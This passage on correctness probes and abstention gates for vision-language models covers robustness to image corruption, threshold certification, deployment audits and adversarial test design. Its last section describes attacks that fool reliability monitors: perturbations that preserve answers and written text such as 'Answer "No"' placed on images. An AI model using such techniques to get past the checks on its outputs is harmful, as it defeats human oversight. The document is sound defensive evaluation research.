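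Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after each alteration. The activations changed more when the answer changed than when it stayed the same, but for visual alterations this difference shrank in the last layers. Late hidden states can therefore change considerably even when the answer doesn't. The study trained no correctness probes, so it is unknown how much a probe's score would change. A builder can measure this by shifting each test image a few pixels and recording the change in score whenever the answer stays the same. If a two-pixel shift lowers the score for "50" from 0.8 to 0.4, a gate set at 0.6 will accept the answer for the original image and reject it for the nearly identical shifted one.

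Output confidence has the opposite problem, because it often stays high when the answer has become wrong. Sui and colleagues defined the error of a prediction as

C = 1 − confidence if the answer is right, and C = confidence if it is wrong

where confidence is the probability of the chosen option. When corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, C rose by 0.679 on average. The old answer's confidence and the new one's must then add up to 1.679, so the average of the two was 0.84. Since the old confidence can't exceed 1, the new, wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.68. When the answer stayed right, confidence fell by just 0.019 on average. A gate that relied on a fall in confidence would miss many of the new errors.

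Borszukovszki and colleagues found much the same for the confidence that models state in words. As they added noise, blur or compression, the accuracy of three leading models from 2023 and 2024 fell faster than their stated confidence. GPT-4V, for instance, correctly identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, then reported "nothing unusual" in a slightly noisy copy with the same confidence. Newer models still have this problem to some extent. When *VLM-UQBench* removed the evidence from the image, the uncertainty scores of each of seven models rose only 57–64% of the time on average.

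A simple instruction sometimes helps more than a new score. Wang and Nalisnick asked VLMs to classify 1,000 photographs with increasing amounts of noise, and accuracy fell as the noise grew. When the prompt also told the models to answer "unknown" if the image was ambiguous, they rejected more of the noisy images and classified the rest much more accurately. A probe for degraded images should also have to beat this prompting baseline.

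### Rotated, blurred and brightened images

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the few corruption tests of hidden-state probes in VLMs. They trained detectors for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ordinary images, then applied them to images that they had randomly rotated, blurred or changed in brightness. The ordinary probe reads the decoder's last layer. VIB-Probe, their own detector, compresses the outputs of all the attention heads, and DHCP uses attention patterns. The AUROCs were:

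| Signal | POPE, clean | POPE, altered | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average entropy | 0.774 | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.510 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.947 | 0.769 | 0.723 | 0.632 |
| DHCP | 0.949 | 0.848 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.738 |

Average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, became almost useless on degraded images. On POPE, the ordinary probe remained somewhat useful, but its score fell by 0.18, while VIB-Probe's fell by only 0.08. The two probes had differed by less than 0.02 on clean POPE images, so the clean results were of little use for predicting the gap on degraded ones.

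Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their information bottleneck isolates the signals of hallucination from visual noise. But DHCP has no bottleneck, and it lost only 0.10 on POPE, much less than the ordinary probe. A good part of the advantage may therefore come from reading attention across the model instead of a single late hidden state. On the captions, DHCP lost almost as much as the ordinary probe, so neither explanation is certain.

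The POPE test also scored responses that Zhang and colleagues had constructed, not the model's own answers. They supplied both a "yes" and a "no", and the detector had to recognise which one contradicted the image. The labels stay valid on altered images, because blurring a photograph of a chair doesn't remove the chair. This avoids the relabelling problem, but the model might not give the answers being scored. In text-only models, Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from ready-made answers could fail completely on answers the model had written. It is therefore unclear whether 0.769 or 0.888 would hold for LLaVA's own answers to the blurred images.

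A builder also can't tell from these figures how much degradation the probes tolerate, because Zhang and colleagues give one AUROC for all three alterations together and don't state how strong the alterations were. A probe might work as well as before on brighter images but barely beat chance on blurred ones. They also trained no new probe on altered images, so the ordinary probe's 0.18 drop in AUROC could mean that the signal had faded or that its direction had changed. The refit test would distinguish between these explanations. If a probe trained on blurred images does well on other blurred images, adding blurred images to the training data should help. All versions of a photograph would then need to go into the same split.

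### Hidden text and unanswerable questions

Yao and colleagues tested whether their probes would detect several sources of uncertainty. They trained the probes on ordinary HierText questions, then made four altered versions of the dataset. The first covered regions of text with white boxes, and the second added random noise to the images. For the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a few words in each question so that it referred to text that didn't exist. The fourth left the images and questions unchanged but started the model's output with a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

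The probes' average abstention accuracy (the share of answers correctly accepted or refused) was 0.825. The hidden-state probes did better on the altered versions of HierText than on the ordinary version in seven of eight cases. Yao and colleagues conclude that the probes learned a general signal of uncertainty.

A gate that refuses everything scores exactly the share of answers that were wrong, so whether 0.825 is a good result depends on that share, which the paper doesn't report. On ordinary HierText, the share was about 0.56 for both models. It must be much higher when a white box hides the text in question, and any attempt to answer a question about nonexistent text is wrong by design. If all the answers were wrong in those two versions and 65% were wrong in the other two, refusing everything would score 0.825, the same as the probes.

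The result does show that the probes' behaviour changed. The published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary HierText imply that the hidden-state gate accepted about 74% of right answers and refused 69% of wrong ones. If these rates had stayed the same, its abstention accuracy would be between 0.69 and 0.74, no matter how many answers were wrong. To reach 0.825, the gate must have refused a larger share of wrong answers or accepted a larger share of right ones.

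But it could do this without ranking answers any better. If 95% of answers are wrong, a gate that refuses 85% of all answers at random has an abstention accuracy of 0.815, because it rightly refuses 80.75% of answers and rightly accepts 0.75%. A probe that gave low scores to any image with a white box would get a similar result. Refusing such images is often sensible, but this probe would also refuse when the box covered a shop's name and the question was about the street sign next to it.

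To settle this, Yao and colleagues would need to report the error rate and the AUROC for each altered version. A more informative test would put boxes of the same size on every image, covering the relevant text in half of them and other text in the rest. A probe that reacts only to the box would then have an AUROC close to 0.5 when predicting whether the relevant text is hidden.

### A robot with a blocked view

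A model that controls a robot makes many decisions in a row, and its monitor has to warn before a mistake becomes a failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, studied this with OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks, for 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

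At every step, they recorded activations from inside one of the model's layers. They then trained a logistic probe to recognise steps shortly before a failure, so here a high score means danger. The training labels marked the last 20 steps before the failure, while the test labels marked the last 15. These are the results for the probe on layer 16, within episodes that failed:

| Change to the camera image | AUROC |
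|---|---:|
| Black rectangle (used in training) | 0.972 |
| Camera jitter | 0.689 |
| Colour shift | undefined |

The probe's AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image. The probe's AUROC overstates its practical value because steps close to failure are rare. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.352, which means that, averaged over possible thresholds, only about a third of the flagged steps were close to a failure.

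The test episodes were also close copies of the training episodes. Mahato and Ren used separate runs for training and testing, but with the same tasks, the same starting positions of the robot and objects, and the same random seed, which also determined the black rectangle. A probe could therefore do well by matching a test situation to one from training in which the robot soon dropped the cup. Splitting the data by episode doesn't prevent this when the test runs repeat the training runs so closely. Mahato and Ren acknowledge the problem and describe their results as retrospective, not as predictions for new episodes.

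The failure labels allow another shortcut. They came from simple rules that marked a failure when the robot took the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress. If none of these rules applied, the failure time was the end of the episode, when time ran out. In those episodes, "shortly before failure" means "late in the episode", so a probe that had learned to track elapsed time would appear to predict failure very well. Nobody checked the recorded failure times by hand.

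Camera jitter is a better test in one respect, since the probe had never seen it. The probe's AUROC of 0.689 under jitter shows that it wasn't reacting only to the black rectangle. But the starting positions and seed were the same, so the probe could still have used elapsed time or a familiar scene.

The colour shift produced no failures in 100 episodes, so there were no steps to detect and AUROC is undefined. The result can't be used to judge the probe. It is strange that the robot never failed with the wrong colours when it failed 43 times out of 100 with normal ones, on the same tasks and from the same starting positions. Mahato and Ren don't comment on this, and it may point to an error in how they ran or recorded that condition. A stronger colour shift might have given a usable mix of successes and failures, but the unexpected result needs an explanation first.

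They also turned the score into warnings. They set the threshold so that 5% of steps in clean episodes exceeded it, and issued a warning after two such steps in a row. The layer-16 probe still gave 3.32 warnings per clean episode, the fewest of any probe they tried. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because "clean" refers only to the camera image, and the robot often failed with a clean image too. The number also depends heavily on the threshold, which they set and tested on the same episodes. Even so, an operator would find it hard to accept three interruptions in a typical undisturbed run. The probe did respond to the black rectangle, giving 10.02 warnings per episode.

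A convincing replication would test the probe on new starting positions and seeds, and compute its uncertainty from whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. It would also include two simple baselines, one given only the camera image and the other only the step number. If the step-number baseline scored close to 0.972, the probe might be detecting little more than how many steps have passed.

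## Setting a threshold and checking it in use

A monitor that interrupts an ordinary run three times, as the OpenVLA probe did, is hard to use even if its scores rank well. Using the scores to decide when to interrupt requires a threshold. The right threshold depends on which mistakes the operator can tolerate, and it can change when the data change.

### Choosing the threshold

The builder sets the threshold using labelled validation answers that were not used to train the probe. Suppose a sign reader gives 500 such answers, 400 right and 100 wrong, and the operator will tolerate a gate that passes 10% of the wrong ones. The builder sorts the wrong answers by score and puts the threshold just above the eleventh highest, so that ten pass. If 280 right answers also pass, the gate accepts 290 of the 500. Its coverage, the share of answers it accepts, is 58%, and its accepted accuracy is 280/290,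 or 96.6%.

The 10% in this example is the wrong-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Many papers instead limit the risk, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong (here 10/290, or 3.4%). The risk matters more to the driver. The wrong-accept rate is more useful for diagnosing the probe, because an increase in the model's errors doesn't change it on its own.

A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each coverage as the threshold moves. Ortiz measured one for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using the model's stated confidence as the score:

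| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Answers accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 292 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 189 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 |

The model mostly reports round values such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the operator has only a few meaningfully different thresholds to choose from. Moving the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83, for example, changes almost nothing. The risk in the last row is estimated from only 52 answers, one of which was wrong, so the true risk could easily be as high as 8.8%.

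*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarises the whole curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The area is useful for comparing scores, but a gate operates at one point on the curve, and two scores with the same area can differ at that point.

Accepted accuracy also means little without coverage, the share of answers accepted. On OCRBench v2 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Yao and colleagues report an accepted accuracy of 86.8% for self-consistency and 78.1% for their hidden-state probe. Their other figures imply that self-consistency accepted only about 16% of answers, while the probe accepted 41%.

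### Two ways for a gate to get worse

Suppose the sign reader's gate works by day as in the validation data, accepting 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. At night the model makes more mistakes, and the probe may also get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. For 100 answers in each case:

| Case | Right / wrong | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Coverage | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
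| Day | 80 / 20 | 56 | 2 | 58% | 96.6% |
| Night, probe unchanged | 50 / 50 | 35 | 5 | 40% | 87.5% |
| Night, probe worse | 50 / 50 | 35 | 20 | 55% | 63.6% |

The first drop, of 9 points, is due entirely to the model's higher error rate. The second, of 24 points, occurs because the probe now lets through 40% of wrong answers instead of 10%.

Odds make the two causes easy to separate. If the gate accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

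odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × a/b

By day this gives 4 × 7 = 28, or 28 right answers for each wrong one. At night the first factor falls from 4 to 1, so the odds fall to 7. If the probe also gets worse at night, a/b falls from 7 to 1.75, and so do the odds.

A new threshold can't undo the second loss. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the acceptance rates in the table correspond to an AUROC of 0.90 for the good probe and 0.71 for the bad one. Raising the bad probe's threshold until the share of wrong answers that pass is back to 10% would let only 31% of right answers pass, and accepted accuracy would be 75%. Getting back to 87.5% would require rejecting about 98 of every 100 answers.

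### Recalibrating on new labels

When only the error rate has changed, a small correction repairs the probabilities. The builder multiplies each score's odds by

(new odds of a right answer) / (old odds of a right answer)

For the sign reader at night, the odds are multiplied by 1/4. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 2.25, so the corrected score is 0.69. To keep accepting only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right, the gate would have to require an uncorrected score of at least 0.973. Estimating the new error rate takes 50–200 labelled examples, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models. With 100 labels and a true rate of 50%, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

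If the scores have also become too extreme or too timid, the builder can fit two numbers instead of one. Platt scaling replaces a score with log-odds z by

p = σ(c·z + d)

and chooses c and d on labelled answers from the new data. The builder can use the same labels to choose a new threshold. As long as c is positive, though, the order of the answers stays the same, so a lost ranking stays lost.

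A negative c is a warning that the ranking has reversed. *RAGScope* (2026) found such a reversal in a learned gate for text-only systems that answer from retrieved documents. The gate's AUROC was 0.879 when all its data sources appeared in training, but 0.218 on one source held out completely. Refitting the gate with 25 labels per source brought the average AUROC to 0.639, no better than the 0.644 of a simple signal that needed no training. *RAGScope* recommends using the untrained signal until there are enough labels from the new source to fit and test a learned gate.

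### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that meets the risk limit on validation data may not meet it on later data, even without distribution shift. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested this on medical images with five open-weight VLMs, including models with 14 and 27 billion parameters. They allowed a risk of 20% and picked the most permissive threshold whose measured risk stayed within it. On the test questions, the risk exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. We should expect roughly half to exceed it, since this rule chooses thresholds right at the limit. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which requires no labels, exceeded the limit in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

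Conformal risk control and the related method Learn-then-Test leave a margin for chance. For each candidate threshold, the builder counts the accepted calibration answers and the wrong ones among them, then calculates an upper bound on the true risk. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 answers and 4 are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence is 8.9%, so this threshold passes a 10% limit. But trying ten thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. To correct for this, the builder can test each at 99.5% confidence, which raises the bound to 12.1%, and the same threshold fails. The gate uses the lowest threshold that passes, or refuses everything if none does.

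With this kind of margin, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' thresholds exceeded the 20% limit in only 1 of 210 cases. The margin lowers coverage, especially at strict limits. With 100 candidate thresholds, a Clopper–Pearson bound can certify a 5% risk only if at least 149 calibration answers pass the threshold and all of them are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a somewhat looser bound, but they could not certify any threshold at 5% when they pooled the five models' answers.

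Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, found a similar drawback for claims about which objects are in a picture. Keeping the measured risk within 5% meant refusing 82% of the claims, even before adding a margin for chance. Readers should also check what level of risk a paper guarantees. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests thresholds for VLM claims at a 10% level, but its guarantee is for 17%.

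These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and future answers is equally likely. In practice, future answers should look like more draws from the same pool as the calibration answers. A new camera can violate this assumption, and so can an attacker who alters images to get them past the gate.

Counting several questions about one image as independent can also violate this assumption. SLAKE, one of the medical datasets, has an average of 11.6 questions per image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split it by question, so their main guarantee covers new questions about familiar images. When they treated each image as one unit, no probe trained only on everyday photographs could certify any answers on SLAKE.

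### Spending labels on the probe or on the threshold

A hospital with 1,000 labelled questions can use all of them to set a threshold for an existing probe, or use half to retrain the probe and half to set its threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared these options using probes originally trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. One of the probes, BICR, compares the model's hidden states for the real image with those for a blank one.

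On SLAKE, setting only the threshold let BICR accept 6.8% of answers at a certified 20% risk, averaged over the five models under one shared guarantee. Retraining BICR raised this to 37.6%, while using the retraining half of the data for Platt scaling instead raised it to 15.0%. Much of the problem was therefore in how BICR ranked the answers. On PATH-VQA, a set of questions about pathology images, no threshold on an existing score could certify any answers, but BICR retrained with 2,500 labels covered 11.4%.

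Retraining can waste labels when a single model's existing probe already ranks answers well. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a certified coverage of 48.7% with the old probe and 5.1% with a retrained one. Retraining split the questions, leaving only 250 to train the probe and 250 to certify its threshold. A builder can try both probes on the same labels, but choosing the better result afterwards requires a statistical correction for that choice.

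AUROC is a poor guide to this choice because it averages over all answers, while a strict gate accepts only the highest-scoring ones. On GMAI-MMBench, a broad medical benchmark, BICR had an AUROC of 0.627 and certified 2.1% of answers. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens had nearly the same AUROC, 0.625, but certified 7.1%.

### Guarantees when the data shift

Weighted conformal methods try to keep the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes. They count each calibration answer in proportion to how much more common its kind of input is in the new data:

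weight = frequency in the new data / frequency in the calibration data

Suppose a gate accepted 800 daytime answers and 200 nighttime answers, and 40 of each were wrong. The risk is 8%. If half the answers it accepts in use will be nighttime answers, each daytime answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each nighttime answer a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted count is 125 wrong out of 1,000, a risk of 12.5%, and the builder can raise the threshold accordingly.

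This works only if a nighttime answer is as likely to be wrong in use as it was in calibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that the calibration data must also cover every kind of input that occurs in use. If the data contain no snowy images, the builder cannot reweight them to estimate how often the model misreads snowy signs. If the model's error rate changes but the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same, the builder needs a different set of weights. The builder therefore has to know what kind of shift has occurred before choosing a correction.

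The weights are also hard to obtain. A builder can count daytime and nighttime images, but images differ in thousands of ways. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study gates that must keep the risk below a limit and also accept a minimum share of answers. They prove that if the builder knows only an upper bound on the weights, no method can in general certify that a gate meets both requirements, however much data it has.

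In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method could certify a threshold in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. It never certified a threshold that violated its guarantees. A weighted conformal method that wasn't designed to meet both guarantees violated them in 40 settings, and an ordinary threshold did so in 662. On a real shift in text questions, from the SQuAD dataset to news articles in NewsQA, Liu and colleagues' method did not certify any threshold. That result is disappointing for an operator, but a later check suggested it was correct, because the required coverage appeared to be unattainable.

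Certified thresholds can still do fairly well on shifts they don't formally cover. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small text models that choose among fixed options, using new topics, changed option lists and other shifts. With a target risk of 10%, the actual risk exceeded the target in 3–5 of 27 tests when the certified threshold was set on a score combining several uncertainty signals, and in 5–15 when it was set on the model's highest option probability. The calibration data for both included two other kinds of shift, which probably helped. A builder can likewise add images taken in rain, at night and with an unfamiliar camera to the calibration set without foreseeing every condition.

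### Abstention in VLMs under shift

Ortiz kept the Gemini gate's threshold at 0.71 when cutting the video from 18 frames to 6. Coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while risk hardly changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. This looks more like a success for the gate, although Ortiz considers it a failure because the model's confidence fell far less than the number of frames. With no threshold, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the missing frames seldom mattered, and the gate rejected enough extra answers to keep the risk steady. The 9.3% risk is uncertain by about 4.5 points, however, because it comes from 161 accepted answers.

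In video, a gate can also wait for more frames. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained a linear probe on hidden states to predict whether the frames so far contained the evidence needed to answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.722 even among the model's wrong answers. Using the probe alongside confidence to decide when to answer raised accuracy by up to 9.75 points for the same amount of video. A car's gate could use such a probe to distinguish a sign still too far away to read from one the model has seen clearly and misread.

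Harder questions can sharply reduce coverage even when the threshold is reset for them. Xu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each version of POPE, aiming for a 10% risk. For LLaVA-1.5, coverage was 28% on the version with randomly chosen absent objects and 3% on the Adversarial version. The score measures how much a claim's probability depends on the image, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73. A modest drop in AUROC can therefore remove most of a gate's coverage when the risk limit is strict.

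Other methods change the model's output or its training. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez, 2026) has the model return image crops that support its answer, and trains a separate selector to judge them. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the selector gave higher coverage at a fixed risk than the alternatives tested, even for o3 and Gemini-3-Pro, closed models that weren't used to train it. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) trains the answering model to represent uncertainty in its weights. It reports better abstention on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions, with the clearest gains at a 1% risk. The models tested were older, and the method requires training the VLM, so a builder who can't modify the VLM can't use it.

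### Watching inputs and scores

After deployment, most answers have no labels, but the builder can still track inputs and scores. Useful measures include image brightness and sharpness, the mix of questions, how far hidden states are from those in the calibration data, and the share of answers the gate accepts.

A probe's acceptance rate can change on new material. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a threshold for a text model's probe for memorised passages so that 10% of scores on general text exceeded it. On other material, the share ranged from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions.

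The acceptance rate can stay steady even when the gate no longer works. In the sign-reader example, the gate accepts 58% of answers by day and 55% at night with the worse probe, while the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 96.6% to 63.6%. An alarm based only on the acceptance rate would probably not detect this drop.

The refusal rate can also be held constant by setting the threshold at a quantile of recent scores instead of a fixed probability, as Wang and Lai do. This handles differences in scale between models. Refusing 35% of object mentions took a threshold of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B's probability of answering "yes", but 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B's. In 18 test runs, the refusal rate stayed within 3.3 points of its target without any labels. But the error rate can still change when the refusal rate doesn't. If the sign reader's gate kept accepting 58% of answers at night, with the good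 probe and normally distributed scores, about 76% of the accepted answers would be correct instead of 87.5%.

Different checks detect different shifts. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each option was predicted in a window of 50 decisions with its usual frequency. This test caught 95–99% of changes in how often each option was correct, while detectors based on confidence and hidden states missed them. For the sign reader, an unusual number of "30" answers would raise an alarm, though the car may just have entered a town. Saeed and colleagues set the alarm levels by simulating streams without any shift and allowing at most 5% of them to raise a false alarm. Setting the limit for a whole stream seems better than setting it for each step, because a small false-alarm rate per step adds up over a long run.

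No check on unlabelled data can detect every harmful change. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models that predict from tables of data, lists a change in the relationship between inputs and correct labels as undetectable without test labels. A correctness probe has the same weakness, because the relationship between hidden states and correctness can change while the inputs and scores look the same as before.

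### Auditing labelled answers

The builder therefore has to keep labelling a random sample of answers, including ones the gate accepted. Operators often label only the refused answers, since people review those anyway. Those labels can show that the gate refuses too often, but they can't reveal any wrong answers it accepted.

The number of labels depends on what the builder wants to estimate. To measure a rate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence takes about

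n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a wrong-accept rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, n is 384. All 384 must be wrong answers, so if the model errs on 20% of questions, the builder needs about 1,900 labelled answers chosen at random. If it errs on 5%, the builder needs about 7,700.

Risk is often easier to measure, because the builder can sample accepted answers directly. Estimating a 10% risk to within 3 points takes 384 accepted answers, regardless of the model's overall error rate. With a separate sample of refused answers and the coverage, the builder can also estimate the wrong-accept rate. In daytime, 3.4% of the sign reader's accepted answers and 43% of its refused ones are wrong. At 58% coverage, about 2 of every 100 answers are wrong and accepted, and about 18 are wrong and refused. The sign reader therefore accepts 2 of its 20 wrong answers, a wrong-accept rate of 10%.

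A smaller regular audit can catch a large failure sooner. Suppose the builder labels 100 accepted answers a week and raises an alarm if 8 or more are wrong. At the daytime risk of 3.4%, false alarms occur in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the risk rises to 12.5%, as it does at night with an unchanged probe, each week's audit has a 94% chance of raising the alarm. Sampling day and night separately matters because a few wrong nighttime answers can go unnoticed in a mostly daytime sample.

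### When to recalibrate and when to retrain

After an alarm, the gate can switch to a stricter threshold while the builder labels new answers. Saeed and colleagues make this switch automatically, using the lower-risk choice from two calibration sets. A stricter threshold is only a stopgap if the probe's ranking has worsened.

The new labels show what to repair. If the model errs more often but the gate still accepts about 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, correcting the odds and choosing a new threshold should be enough. These changes should also be enough if both acceptance rates have risen or fallen together and AUROC is unchanged. If the gate accepts many more wrong answers but no more right ones, the probe needs refitting.

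Some changes call for new labels even if no alarm has gone off. Khanmohammadi and colleagues advise certifying the threshold again after a change of scanner, patient mix or question style. A new prompt, a new image size or a change to how the system computes the score should count as well. Xu and colleagues let the system zoom in on uncertain parts of an image, which raised some scores. When they kept the old threshold, the risk exceeded its limit in all 300 random splits of the data. When they recalculated the threshold on the new scores, the risk stayed within the limit in every split, and zooming raised certified coverage at a 10% risk from 23% to 32%.

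A retrained probe should replace the old one only after beating it on held-out answers. Saeed and colleagues use a similar rule for updates to the model itself, which must pass a statistical test on the new data and lose no more than 5 points of accuracy on the old. For the sign reader, this rule would stop a probe refitted at night from getting worse by day unnoticed. The new probe then needs its own threshold, set on labels that the builder did not use to train it or to choose it over the old one.

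## Designing a test with adversarial images

Recalibration and audits deal with data that drift on their own, but an attacker can choose the image, for example to get a false expense claim paid or to make a car misread a speed limit. The gate's error rate on ordinary images is then a poor guide to its error rate on the attacker's. A test for this starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

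### Writing down the threat model

Two examples show how much threat models can differ:

| | Uploaded receipt | Roadside sign |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the image | Every pixel of the file | The surface of the sign, which a camera then photographs |
| Knowledge | The true total, probably the question, perhaps the VLM's weights | The true speed limit, perhaps little about the car's software |
| Limit on changes | A clerk must not notice them | Other drivers must not notice them |
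| Failure | The gate accepts a wrong total | The gate accepts a wrong speed, or defers at every sign |

A probe that withstands one of these attackers could easily fail against the other. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a tester should state whether the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and data, and any randomness when it runs, and whether the attacker can query it. For a correctness probe, the tester should also state whether the attacker knows the probe's weights, the layer and token it reads, the gate's threshold and the question given to the VLM. The question matters because *Line of Sight* (2025) found that perturbations that changed a VLM's answer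 to one prompt often didn't work with another. A car uses the same question at every sign, but someone who alters a photograph on a website may not know which question a visitor's assistant will use.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and gray-box if they have something in between. An attack on an open-weight VLM with a private probe is gray-box. Keeping the probe private probably gives little protection. Carlini and colleagues accept keeping part of a defense secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. A defender can easily retrain a probe, but the new one would probably learn a similar direction from the same hidden states, and an attacker could train one too.

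The main test should therefore be white-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for this choice because it gives the most accurate upper bound on robustness. A probe that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should withstand one with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Most tests limit the attacker by a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8. This limit is easy to verify but crude. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness within such a budget doesn't guarantee robustness to more realistic attacks, but a system that fails within it will almost certainly fail under them too.

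Some realistic attacks are plainly visible. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote short phrases in red, such as 'Answer "No"', near the centre of 560 images. This changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of them. A test that limits perturbations to 8/255 excludes such writing, so a probe could pass it and still fail on images with writing on them.

The tester also has to define failure in advance. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which make a system accept wrong answers, from under-confidence attacks, which make it reject right ones. Over-confidence is the main risk for an expense system, but both kinds matter for a car. A sensible approach is to fix the gate's threshold on ordinary data and set a limit for each kind of error. For example, a gate that normally passes 10% of wrong answers might fail the test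 if it passes more than 20% of them on adversarial images.

### When the answer changes and when it doesn't

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a 50 mph sign so that the VLM answers "60". A good probe should give this answer a low score. Researchers can test this by collecting answers that perturbations made wrong and checking whether the probe ranks them below correct ones.

Now suppose the VLM still answers "50", but the probe's score falls from 0.88 to 0.06. The gate then rejects a correct answer. An answer-preserving test checks for this kind of failure by requiring the answer to stay exactly the same, so that only the reliability signal can change. It also covers wrong answers, whose scores an attacker would want to raise.

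The best evidence on detecting VLM answers that perturbations have made wrong comes from reliability signals other than correctness probes. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs on images from two existing attacks, using 200 yes-or-no questions per attack. The models answered between 21% and 61% of the questions correctly. Average AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.64 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, to 0.86 for a new score that needs no training. HiddenDetect, which uses hidden states but was designed to catch harmful requests, reached 0.68.

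These figures probably overstate how well the scores would hold up against a determined attacker, because the attacks were built on a separate vision encoder and targeted the answers, not the scores. The new score's AUROC of 0.999 for one model on the adversarial images also looks too high, given that it was only 0.553 for the same model on ordinary hallucination questions. If nearly all the wrong answers on the adversarial images were "yes", the answer word alone could produce such a figure, so this test also needs the answer-prior control.

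An attack can make the score uninformative even when it isn't designed to target the score. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested image classifiers that estimate their own uncertainty. For one classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve for telling correct from wrong predictions fell from 98.7% on unaltered images to 56.2% under a small perturbation and 7.8% under a larger one. The drop exaggerates how much worse the classifier became at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, because this measure also depends on the share of correct predictions, which the attack changed.

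Researchers first studied the answer-preserving case in image classifiers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made classifiers more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones without changing any prediction. They note that such an attack can use smaller perturbations than one that must change the prediction, and that monitoring accuracy won't reveal it. Auditing the accepted answers still could, because more of them would be wrong.

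A white-box test by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, which excluded only 41 of 12,000 items, provides direct evidence on how VLM correctness probes handle perturbations that preserve the model's answer. There appears to be no comparable test of whether a trained correctness probe catches answers that an attacker has made wrong. Both tests are worth running because a perturbation can affect the internal states that a probe uses. *Corrupted but Correct* describes perturbed images that corrupt a VLM's internal processing while its answer stays correct.

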